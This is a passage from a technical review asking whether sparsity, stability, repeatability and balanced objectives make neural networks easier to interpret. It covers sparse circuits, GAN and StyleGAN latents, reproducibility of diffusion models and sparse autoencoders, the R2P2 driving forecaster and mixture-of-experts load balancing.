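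Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid pruning. Their test, described earlier, checks whether a short rule can identify when one weight matters. They applied it to Gao and colleagues' sparse model, to a sparse and a dense model from Drori that share an architecture and training text, and to Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

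| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Strict test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In the strict test, the researchers scored each rule on ten further samples of text, and the average had to exceed the threshold and be clearly above the noise. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns.

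In Pythia-70m, a dense control, about one weight in eight passes when researchers use the same text to write and score the rule, but almost none pass the stricter test of repeated checks. Lasting differences between weights accounted for 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but only 47 per cent in Pythia-70m, where the rest depended on which text the researchers used.

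Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, because Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia-70m differ in training data and design as well as in sparsity. Weights with large effects were easier to explain, and dense models have few of them. But even among weights with effects of similar size, those in the sparse models were easier to explain.

The percentages don't show how many weights each model has. For every million weights in the dense model, about 15,000 would pass the strict test and 985,000 would not. Drori's sparse model sets about 98 per cent of its weights to zero, which would leave about 20,000 nonzero weights per million. Roughly 1,900 of those would pass and about 18,000 would not. The dense model would therefore contain more explainable weights, but also far more unexplained ones.

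Most of the rules check for one token or a short list of tokens, and few look beyond two or three neighbouring ones. In one case they added useful detail about a unit that responds to numbers. Each of its nine incoming weights had its own rule, and several of the rules separated numbers with one, two and three digits. The pass rate also depends on which language model writes the rules. Four rule-writers gave rates up to about 30 percentage points apart, although the order of the four tested models stayed the same. Even a weight whose rule passes is only partly understood.

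### Sparse circuits in dense models

Researchers can sometimes extract small circuits from a model that wasn't trained to be sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates a weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. This creates intermediate units between the two matrices, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. Researchers can then rank these units, keep some and switch off the rest.

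They compared this method with others that replace part of a model, matching the replacements so that each predicted ordinary text about equally well. On GPT-2 and on Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the circuits from this method typically needed fewer active connections to perform a task. Fitting the factors took less than 1 per cent of the data that the trained alternatives used. Exact factorisations without zeros did not give the same advantage, so the advantage came from the sparse connections.

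Even the ordinary units of a dense model may be more useful than the theory of superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of language models are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce, and they use these units to trace circuits.

Both findings concern how few parts a circuit needs, and neither shows that people understand those parts. They do mean that a developer who credits sparse training with a small circuit should compare that circuit with the best one anyone can extract from a dense model, as well as the one that the same pruning method finds there.

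### Rewarding compressible activations

Another possible economy is to make a network's activations easy to summarise. Sheppard and colleagues train a main network alongside an autoencoder that they call a unified factored organizer. It receives the main network's activations, passes them through a narrow layer of a few numbers and tries to rebuild them. The main network minimises

task error + λ × rebuilding error,

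so training favours activations that the autoencoder can compress. The method first scales the activations to a standard size, since otherwise the main network could reduce the second term just by shrinking them. The autoencoder itself learns only from the activations it already rebuilds best. If it learned from all of them, it might adapt to the irregular ones and remove the pressure to change them.

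The researchers tested this on the Picbreeder butterfly. In one version, the autoencoder had to compress each hidden unit's 65,536-pixel picture into two numbers. The hidden pictures became more symmetric and regular than those from ordinary training. However, the researchers judged the pictures by eye, their figures show successful runs, and they report that results vary with the random seed. The main network also reproduced the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

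Regularity can also take different forms, and in this version many hidden units had nearly the same picture. Do and colleagues, whom Sheppard and colleagues cite as related work, got clearer pictures by removing such duplicates. They also found that pictures that compress poorly as PNG files tended to do best with more layers. The relationship was noisy, but it helped narrow the search for a suitable number of layers.

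Kevin Xu's undergraduate thesis, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026), tries a more objective measure. According to Sheppard and colleagues, it applies image-analysis techniques such as total variation to the activations. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a picture with fine, irregular detail scores high and a smooth one scores low. However, a blank picture gets the lowest possible score, zero, even though it contains no useful information. Like the score that Do and colleagues use, total variation does not show whether anyone understands the network.

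#### Faster learning

Sheppard and colleagues got their most striking results from a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 is 102, which wraps round to 5. They trained the transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it first reached 99 per cent accuracy on the other half. Networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking.

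With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach the target. The best organizer, which compressed patterns of attention, cut this about twelvefold, to 8,000. All eight runs succeeded in both cases. Without weight decay, the same kind of organizer reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of its eight runs never reached the target.

These figures count the transformer's training steps. Each step takes more computation with an organizer because a second network must also be run and trained, so the saving in computation would be smaller than the saving in steps. The researchers also tuned the organizers' settings by trial and error. They chose the amount of weight decay partly because it gave a reliable baseline of about 100,000 steps, so a baseline tuned for speed might have needed fewer.

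The 12-fold gain measures how quickly the transformer learned to solve new problems. Sheppard and colleagues regard it as evidence of better internal structure, which is plausible because earlier work found highly regular activations in networks that had learned modular arithmetic. But they did not test whether people could explain or predict the faster-learning transformer better than the slower one. One of their controls also weakens the inference. An autoencoder with fixed random weights had learned nothing about which activations were regular, but it still made learning about three times as fast in one setting.

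## Does stability make the inside easier to understand?

"Stable" can mean that a generative network trained without oscillating or collapsing, that its output changes smoothly with its latents, or that retraining it gives the same result. A network can have any of these properties without the others, and each relates differently to whether people can understand the network.

### Training without oscillation or collapse

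GANs are notoriously unstable to train because two networks learn at once, and each step by one changes the problem the other has to solve. Suppose every real data point is 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and scores how artificial a sample looks as ψ times the sample. A generated sample then scores θψ and a real one scores 0. The discriminator's steps raise θψ and the generator's steps lower it:

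θ → θ − ηψ

ψ → ψ + ηθ

Here η is the step size. Training should end with both weights at 0, but each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by 1 + η², so the weights spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 64 per cent in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

Larger GANs have further problems. Early in training, the generated images may not overlap with the real ones at all. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, log 2, whether the generated images are slightly wrong or pure noise, so it provides no signal for improving the generator. The generator may also collapse onto a few images that the current discriminator accepts, then switch to others once the discriminator learns to reject them.

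One remedy uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example it equals |θ|, which falls steadily as θ approaches 0. But like any score that depends only on the two distributions, it is the same for a generator and for a copy with rotated latents. A remedy could still affect which of these equivalent generators training reaches, much as SGD noise did in the linear networks of Arditi and colleagues.

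An Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Choice cell architecture and stable neighbor match training to increase interpretability*, treats unstable training and poor interpretability as separate problems. Its method for stabilising training pairs generated samples with real ones and uses the pairs to approximate a Wasserstein distance. For interpretability, it introduces a component called a choice cell, whose hidden representation reduces to a probability distribution with an intuitive meaning. A "choice generator", which combines this cell with several smaller generators, performed comparably to other popular generators. A GAN built with both methods could be stable and interpretable, but the interpretability would come from the architecture.

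### A smooth map from latents to images

StyleGAN, a GAN known for its realistic faces, first converts its random input z into a second vector, w, and then builds the image g(w) from it. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced perceptual path length, a measure of smoothness based on how much the image visibly changes along a path through latent space. By this measure, images change more evenly with w than with z.

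In the next version, StyleGAN2, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a training penalty for uneven change:

E[(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²].

J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to w, and y is an image of random Gaussian noise. The length of Jᵀy measures how quickly a change in w can move the picture in direction y. The target a is a running average of these lengths. Karras and colleagues show that when there are many latents, the penalty is lowest when J stretches every direction in latent space equally, and by the same amount at every w.

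On faces, adding the penalty reduced the path length from 158.0 to 122.5 and hardly changed image quality. On cars, the path length fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 2.83 to 3.43. The stretching factors became more equal but not identical. Karras and colleagues also found that smoother generators were easier to invert. They could usually recover a w that recreated a StyleGAN2 picture almost perfectly. This helps to show whether a picture came from a particular network.

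However, the penalty cannot favour readable latents, because mixing them with a rotation U changes Jᵀy to UJᵀy, which has the same length. Stretching all latent directions equally can even remove a reason for the latents to separate, as it did for the VAE in the earlier rectangle example.

In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) measured how images change along different latent directions in seven kinds of GAN. At many points in latent space, they computed a matrix of second derivatives of perceptual distance. The matrix's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strongly the image changes along it. A few directions accounted for most of the change, and the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. In GANs trained on faces, leading directions corresponded to which way the head faced, sex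 or age. Over half of the people in a perceptual study saw no change along the weakest directions.

This pattern appeared in GANs trained without the path-length penalty, including the original StyleGAN, so the penalty cannot be its general cause. The ranking also relies on directions having unequal effects. If a generator stretched every direction equally by Wang and Ponce's perceptual measure, their method would have no leading directions to find. (StyleGAN2's penalty uses differences between pixels, so satisfying it perfectly would not guarantee this.)

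Even an interpretable direction need not be unique. Wang and Ponce point out that if you take the "age" direction and add a component that has almost no visible effect, the new direction also changes age. Two directions can therefore be far apart in latent space but change the image in ways that look the same to a viewer.

### Diffusion models trained on separate data

A stricter test is to train a network again on different examples. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. With 100 photographs or fewer in each set, the models reproduced their training images. With 100,000, two models that started from the same noise generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble the photographs in either set.

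GANs and VAEs don't usually do this, because their latents can rotate between runs. In a diffusion model, the starting noise has the same coordinates as the image. With no randomness added along the way, the path from noise to picture follows

dx/dσ = −σ ∇ log p(x; σ),

where σ is the noise level and p(x; σ) is the density of the data after adding that much noise. Everything on the right depends on the data and the noise, so two models that both learn the gradient accurately must turn the same noise into the same picture.

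Models can also agree for a simpler reason. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 face images (*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, 2026). All four models produced similar pictures from the same noise. A formula that used only the mean and covariance of the pixels predicted much of the result, and two large random samples of faces have almost the same mean and covariance. When the researchers divided the data so that these statistics differed, the models agreed much less.

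The agreement weakens in fine detail. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) gave two separately trained models the same lightly noised photographs and compared the directions in which the models changed them. At the lowest noise level, the cosine similarity was only 0.55 (1 would mean identical directions), although the finished pictures still looked alike.

Two models can also agree because they share an error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues state that agreement shows low variance, meaning the result depends little on the particular training images, but does not show how close the result is to the truth. When they trained networks on artificial images whose best denoiser was partly known, the networks retained some wave-like patterns that the best denoiser would have removed. Retraining the same architecture would probably repeat this mistake. *On the Anisotropy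 of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the link between such patterns and convolutional diffusion models, but notes that transformers do not appear to produce them.

All these comparisons concern what the models compute, not how they compute it. The convolutional networks and transformers in Wang and colleagues' experiment generated similar faces even though they divide the computation differently. The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared had the same architecture and practically the same output, but still differed internally. Agreement between diffusion models is therefore good evidence that they have learned similar distributions, but weak evidence that an explanation of one network's parts would fit the other.

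### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers can also leave the network alone and retrain only the tool they use to study it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, once by the encoder's directions and once by the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

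Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42 per cent of them. Two SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted where the feature was active. The nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Someone who studied only the second SAE might have missed the citation feature.

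#### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent. Removing the repeatable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unrepeatable ones, which were active less often. The unrepeatable features were also more likely to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

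The individual directions of these features rarely came back, but the lower-dimensional region they spanned did, so the features were not simply noise. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but found different directions within the plane on different runs. As in the rotation argument, a description of the whole plane could be repeatable even if a description of any one direction in it is not. The researchers do not claim that every unrepeatable feature in a real language model arises this way.

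As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unrepeatable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. An older type of SAE, which penalises the sum of its feature activations, had almost no unrepeatable features, but it reconstructed the network's activations less accurately. An SAE with more repeatable features can therefore leave more of the network undescribed.

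Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can score well on ordinary quality measures even when few of their features match those learned from more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2.2 per cent of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 28.9 per cent.

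Automatic descriptions can be misleading too. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score highly, but the share of repeatable features fell sharply, so checking repeatability exposed a failure that they would have missed from the description scores alone.

### Matching dictionaries is not enough

An SAE's learned directions form its dictionary, and the weights it gives them for one input form a code. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require both to repeat. Suppose two independently trained SAEs have encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE model is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering and change of signs Π satisfies

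‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The tolerances ε_z and ε_D should be small. This definition requires only that runs agree with each other, so the directions need not match any true concept.

Two SAEs can have exactly the same dictionary and still produce different codes. Take a dictionary with four directions in a plane:

- (1, 0) and (0, 1);
- (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

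Suppose a code may use only two directions at a time. The point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly, but they have no active direction in common, so an SAE that used one code would activate different features from an SAE that used the other. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this form to prove that a fixed dictionary does not guarantee a unique code.

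They also prove near-identifiability under certain conditions. Both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input accurately. The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, must be close to perpendicular, which the third and fourth directions above are not. The inputs must also combine the directions in varied ways and amounts so that, for instance, no two directions always appear together. The dictionaries and codes then agree up to order, sign and small errors that shrink to zero as the reconstruction improves. When the researchers later checked the proof in the formal language Lean, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

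They used this theory to make three changes to a standard SAE. They allowed negative entries in the code, added a penalty that pushes jointly active directions towards being perpendicular, and used an encoder that computes the code in several steps. In the simpler of two tests on artificial data, the overlap between the active entries of two runs rose from 0.113 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. On activations from Pythia-160M, the results were mixed. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Probing accuracy measures how well a few SAE features can identify concepts that people have named.

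| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Probing accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.909 |
| Negative entries | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| Penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| Multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.908 |

The version with the lowest reconstruction error had the least overlap between runs, although the sizes of its entries agreed better than the standard version's. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution consistently. The theorem also gives its strongest guarantee when reconstruction is nearly perfect, and here it was not.

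The last column is the most relevant to meaning. Allowing negative entries raised the overlap by more than half, but probing accuracy barely changed. The standard SAE did best on another test, which involves switching off a few features to remove an unwanted association from a classifier. In this experiment, making the codes more repeatable did not make them more useful for finding or removing concepts that people recognise.

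### Perfectly repeatable and still wrong

Principal component analysis makes it easy to calculate the difference between repeatable and meaningful components. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. It returns the same components every time on the same data, apart from their signs, unless two directions have equal variance.

Suppose reading and arithmetic are independent skills, each with a variance of 1. Pupils take a test of word problems, where the score is reading plus 0.6 times arithmetic, and a test of plain sums, where it is 0.8 times arithmetic. (All scores are relative to the average.) The two tests have variances of 1.36 and 0.64 and a covariance of 0.48. The components are then

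- 0.894 × (reading + arithmetic), with variance 1.6;
- 0.447 × (arithmetic − reading), with variance 0.4.

Scores from thousands of other pupils would give almost the same components. No general ability factor produced the data, though a psychologist might reasonably name the first component "general ability" and use it to predict scores. Training that improved only a pupil's reading would change both components, so anyone who treated them as separate skills would predict its effects wrongly.

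The method requires the components to be perpendicular, but the two skills affect the tests in directions about 53 degrees apart. The components are repeatable because of the method's requirement, just as two diffusion models can share a preference because of their architecture.

### Which claims need repeatability

If a developer claims a list is the complete set of features in a network, applying the same method to the same network again should produce the same list, because two substantially different lists cannot both be complete. Repeatability is therefore necessary for this claim, but the test scores show that it is not sufficient.

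A claim about one direction can be tested even if no other SAE finds that direction. Suppose a researcher says that a certain direction in a language model tracks legal citations and affects the next word. The researcher can check this on new text and by changing the activation along that direction. These checks have to give the same answer when someone repeats them, but the direction can be one of several good ways to describe the same activations.

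An explanation of one trained network, such as a map of StyleGAN2's latent directions, can be correct even if retraining would produce a network that works differently. Developers need to repeat the training when they credit the training method, for example by claiming that it produces readable latents. A single readable network might be the result of a lucky random seed, as with some of those that Locatello and colleagues trained.

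Repeatability alone can support only claims about consistency. For example, a studio that wants a retrained network to produce the same face as the original from the same noise can test for that without knowing how either network generates faces.

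## Does balancing a model's objectives make it easier to understand?

"Balance" can mean an even tradeoff between covering the data and avoiding bad samples, or it can mean using a network's components evenly. Neither makes a network interpretable by itself, but how developers enforce even use can affect whether the components develop functions that people can name.

### Coverage against precision

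Suppose that at a junction 49 per cent of drivers turn left, 49 per cent turn right and 2 per cent mount the kerb, so p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). One forecasting model predicts almost no right turns, with q = (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Another spreads probability too widely, with q = (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), and so predicts that about a third of drivers will mount the kerb.

| Model | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) | Sum |
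|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores right turns | 1.24 | 0.58 | 1.82 |
| Spreads too widely | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

KL(p ‖ q) is higher for the first model, but KL(q ‖ p) is higher for the second. KL(p ‖ q) averages over what drivers do, so the right turns that the first model underpredicts add 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its total. KL(q ‖ p) averages over what the model forecasts, so those right turns have a weight of only 0.02, while the second model's excess kerb strikes add 0.34 × log(0.34/0.02), or 0.96, to its total.

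Each direction also limits the penalty for one of the faults. If the first model never forecast a right turn, KL(p ‖ q) would be infinite, but KL(q ‖ p) would be only 0.68. If drivers never mounted the kerb and turned left and right equally often, the second model's KL(q ‖ p) would be infinite, but its KL(p ‖ q) would be only 0.42. The sum is infinite in both cases, so a model trained to minimise it must avoid both faults.

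Researchers often call the two goals diversity (or recall) and precision. The method in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (Verine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2023) lets the user choose the trade-off between them. But both KL terms depend only on p and q, so by the rotation argument no weighting of them can favour a readable network over an unreadable one with the same outputs.

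### A forecaster of car journeys

*R2P2* (Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza, 2018) introduced a generative network that balances these goals. The network receives a car's recent path and an overhead map made from laser scans and other sensor data, and generates paths the car might take next. Each new position is where the car would be at constant velocity, plus a learned acceleration and random noise. Any path can be traced back to the noise that produced it, so the network is a normalizing flow and gives an exact density q(x) for any path x.

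Training minimises

H(p, q) + β H(q, p̃).

The first term rewards coverage of the paths that drivers took. The second penalises forecasts that are unlikely under p̃, a simple stand-in for the unknown density p. The researchers fit p̃ first and keep it fixed while they train q.

The second term resembles KL(q ‖ p) but leaves out −H(q), the part that rewards variety. On its own, it would be lowest for a model that always forecast the single likeliest path. The first term prevents this, but the compromise is slightly biased. Even if p̃ were exactly p, the best q would be

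q(x) = p(x) / (c − β log p(x)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. At the junction above, β = 0.1 would lower the forecast chance of a kerb strike from 2 per cent to about 1.5, and β = 1 would lower it to about 0.5. This matters if the purpose of the forecasts is to warn of rare dangers.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested R2P2 on KITTI, an existing driving dataset with about 3,100 training examples, and on a larger dataset of their own. To collect it, they drove a van with cameras and a laser scanner around mostly suburban parts of northern California for about three hours, favouring routes with many junctions and turns. The new dataset has more than 10,000 training examples and 1,200 test examples. The table shows the results for the version of R2P2 that uses both the past path and the map. Higher is better in the two middle columns. The last column gives the squared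 error of the best of 12 forecasts, so lower is better.

| Data | β | Coverage, −H(p, q) | Sample quality, −H(q, p̃) | Best of 12 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| California | 0 | 70.20 | −125.0 | 1.530 |
| California | 0.1 | 66.89 | −119.0 | 1.860 |
| KITTI | 0 | 67.70 | −131.6 | 1.574 |
| KITTI | 0.3 | 65.80 | −130.8 | 1.282 |

On the California data, the second term improved sample quality by 6 and reduced coverage by about 3.3. On KITTI, sample quality improved by only 0.8, about one standard error. The sample-quality score favors the model because it uses the same p̃ that the model trained against. The average squared distance between all the forecasts and the real path, which does not depend on p̃, fell only from 11.25 to 10.68 on the California data. In the example pictures, fewer forecasts ran into obvious obstacles.

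These experiments measure diversity and precision, which are what the researchers claim for R2P2. They did not test whether anyone understood the model.

### A patent application that promises an interpretable model

A year later, Vernaza, Rhinehart and colleagues (2019) made the stronger claim in *Balancing Diversity And Precision Of Generative Models With Complementary Density Estimators*, a patent application from NEC Laboratories America. They describe a way to train two density estimators together and say that this improves efficiency, stability and the balance of diversity and precision "while producing an interpretable model".

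The first estimator, q, generates samples, as in R2P2. The second, v, replaces the fixed p̃ and learns alongside q. The application aims to minimise KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p), including the entropy term that R2P2 omits. H(q, p), the average of −log p over the model's samples, is difficult to compute because p has no known formula. The application works around this in four steps.

1. For any positive number v, −log p ≥ 1 − p/v − log v, and the two sides are equal when v = p.
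2. Multiplying by q and adding up over all x gives H(q, p) ≥ 1 − Σ (pq/v + q log v). For continuous data, the sum is an integral.
3. The bound is tightest when v minimises pq/v + q log v at each point. The derivative with respect to v is q(v − p)/v², which is negative when v is below p and positive when v is above it. The minimum is therefore at v = p, whatever q is, provided that q is not zero.
4. The sum of pq/v is the average of q/v over real data, and the sum of q log v is the average of log v over the model's samples. Training can estimate both without a formula for p.

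Vernaza and colleagues use the third step to argue that training is more stable, because v has a fixed target. In a GAN, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), which changes whenever the generator does. For the kerb strikes in the junction example, that output is 0.5 for the model that omits right turns and 0.06 for the one that spreads too widely, while the best v is 0.02 for both.

The target stays fixed only if v is flexible enough to reach it. The application also recommends using knowledge about the data to restrict v, and a mistaken restriction makes the target move again. Suppose v has to give left turns and kerb strikes the same value. The best shared value is the average of their true probabilities, weighted by q, which is about 0.48 for the model that ignores right turns and 0.25 for the other. A restriction that is true of p would not cause this problem.

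A fixed target also does not guarantee smooth training. Until v reaches p, the bound is below the true H(q, p), and q can reduce its loss by exploiting errors in v. The application contains no experiments, so its claims about stability, efficiency and interpretability are untested there.

### Where the readability comes from

R2P2 does contain a part that people can read, a map of costs over the area around the car. It divides that area into a grid and makes p̃ a product of separate probabilities, one for the car's position at each time step. Taking −log of each probability gives every grid cell a cost, and the cost of a path is the sum over the cells it visits. If a cell on the road costs 3 and a cell inside a hedge costs 9, a five-step path along the road costs 15, while one with two steps in the hedge costs 27. In the paper's examples, heat maps of these costs over the street show low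 costs on roads and high costs on visible obstacles.

The balance did not produce this map. Rhinehart and colleagues finished training p̃ before they began training q, so changing β could not alter the map. They also tried another form of p̃, a bell curve centred on the path the driver took. The second term then becomes a squared distance from that path, and the objective still balances coverage against precision but gives no map to read.

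The map is simple partly because it ignores the order of the positions, so a path and its exact reverse have the same cost. It also leaves out how the network behind q chooses a path, since it describes only p̃.

Balancing the objectives could still help a reader predict the model's behaviour, though it would not help them understand its internal computation. When β is above zero, training pushes q's forecasts toward low-cost areas of the map, so the map may become a better guide to what q will forecast. The improvement in sample quality on the California data is consistent with this.

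A driving system from 2019, the *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, also relies on intermediate outputs that people can draw. It detects surrounding objects in 3D, forecasts their paths and assigns a cost to each position the car could occupy. It then generates physically possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Here too, the designers decided in advance that the network would produce these costs.

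The second estimator in the patent application doesn't need to have such a form. Vernaza and colleagues define v as exp(V), where V can be any neural network that assigns a score to x, and they suggest a convolutional network for images. They describe v as interpretable and say that it can incorporate domain knowledge, but they don't specify what a person could understand. If training succeeds, v(x) has a definite meaning, since it estimates the density of the data at x. But that meaning doesn't explain how V computes its score, and people can easily misread even an exact density.

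An experiment could separate the effect of the form from the effect of the objective. It would need four versions of the system, trained on the same data with several random seeds:

- v is a map of costs, and q trains on both terms;
- v is a map of costs, and q trains on coverage alone;
- v is an unrestricted network that scores whole paths, and q trains on both terms;
- v is an unrestricted network, and q trains on coverage alone.

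In the versions where q trains on coverage alone, v would still be trained but would not affect q. Participants would see the cost map or, for an unrestricted v, a picture of how its score changes as one point on the path moves. They would predict which of two paths is more likely under q, and whether a van parked in one lane would reverse the order. The correct answers are known because q gives exact densities.

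If participants did better with cost maps however q was trained, the form would explain the improvement, whereas the objective would explain it if they did better whenever q was trained on both terms. Another group should answer without any picture, because people may find it easy to predict a forecaster that avoids obstacles from common sense.

### Even use of experts

Developers of language models use "balance" in a different sense. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of these layers and uses eight per token.

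Left alone, a router may come to favour a few experts, which then receive most of the training and become still more attractive. The usual remedy is a load-balancing penalty,

α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α sets the strength. With four experts and one expert per token, N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1 if all four share the work evenly and 4 if one does everything. Because fᵢ comes from counting, it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Training therefore works through Pᵢ, lowering the router's probabilities for busy experts.

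Some pressure to balance the experts is useful. *OLMoE*, a 2024 report on an open mixture-of-experts model, found that a balancing penalty improved both training and validation loss, but warned that it might stop experts from specialising by subject. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for balancing, which are to stop a few experts from taking over and to keep all the chips equally busy. The second may require more evenness than is good for the model.

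#### Which tokens to balance over

Suppose experts 1 and 2 handle only computer code, and experts 3 and 4 handle only novels. In a batch that is half code and half novels, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, so N Σ fᵢPᵢ is 1. A router that ignored the text and chose experts at random would also score 1, so the penalty favours neither specialised experts nor interchangeable ones.

In a batch that contains only code, the specialised model sends half the tokens to expert 1 and half to expert 2, and its score rises to 2, while the random router still scores 1. Balancing within such a batch therefore penalises specialisation, even if the model uses all its experts equally over the whole dataset.

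This happens in practice because developers divide each training batch into micro-batches, which may contain only a few texts, often on the same subject. Many training programs compute the penalty separately for each micro-batch. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often the router chose each expert across the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert in the comparison they show received more than 15 per cent of the tokens from code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20 per cent of the tokens from mathematics, and the router tended to choose different experts for different subjects.

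The predictions also improved. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, counting over 512 texts instead of 4 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.167 to 8.038. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues computed the counts from a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as low as with the whole batch, so the variety of the tokens mattered more than their number.

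Another method removes the penalty. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) adds an adjustable bias to each expert's routing score and updates it according to the expert's recent load, which evens out the load without adding a competing gradient. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says this method gives experts the most freedom to specialise, and names DeepSeek-V3 as a model that uses it. The choice of batch still matters. When Qiu and colleagues tried the method, perplexity was 8.521 when expert load was counted over 4 texts and 8.080 when it was counted over 512.

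#### Conflicts that remain

Even whole-batch balancing can cause problems when all the data are similar, as they often are when developers adapt a finished model to one subject. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop. The balancing penalty sends tokens to unsuitable experts, which then learn from the same material and become more alike. Because the experts differ less, the router's choices become more uniform. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) calls the conflict between decisive routing and even use of experts the "specialization-balance dilemma".

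Guo and colleagues kept the balancing penalty and added two terms to the training objective. One pushes the outputs of experts working on the same token towards being perpendicular, and the other rewards routing scores that vary more from token to token. Together they reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45 per cent while keeping the load about as even as before. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfectly even use and strongly separated experts can coexist, but not that training will find such a solution. Even separated experts may not have jobs we can name, since two experts can have perpendicular outputs and both be impossible to describe.

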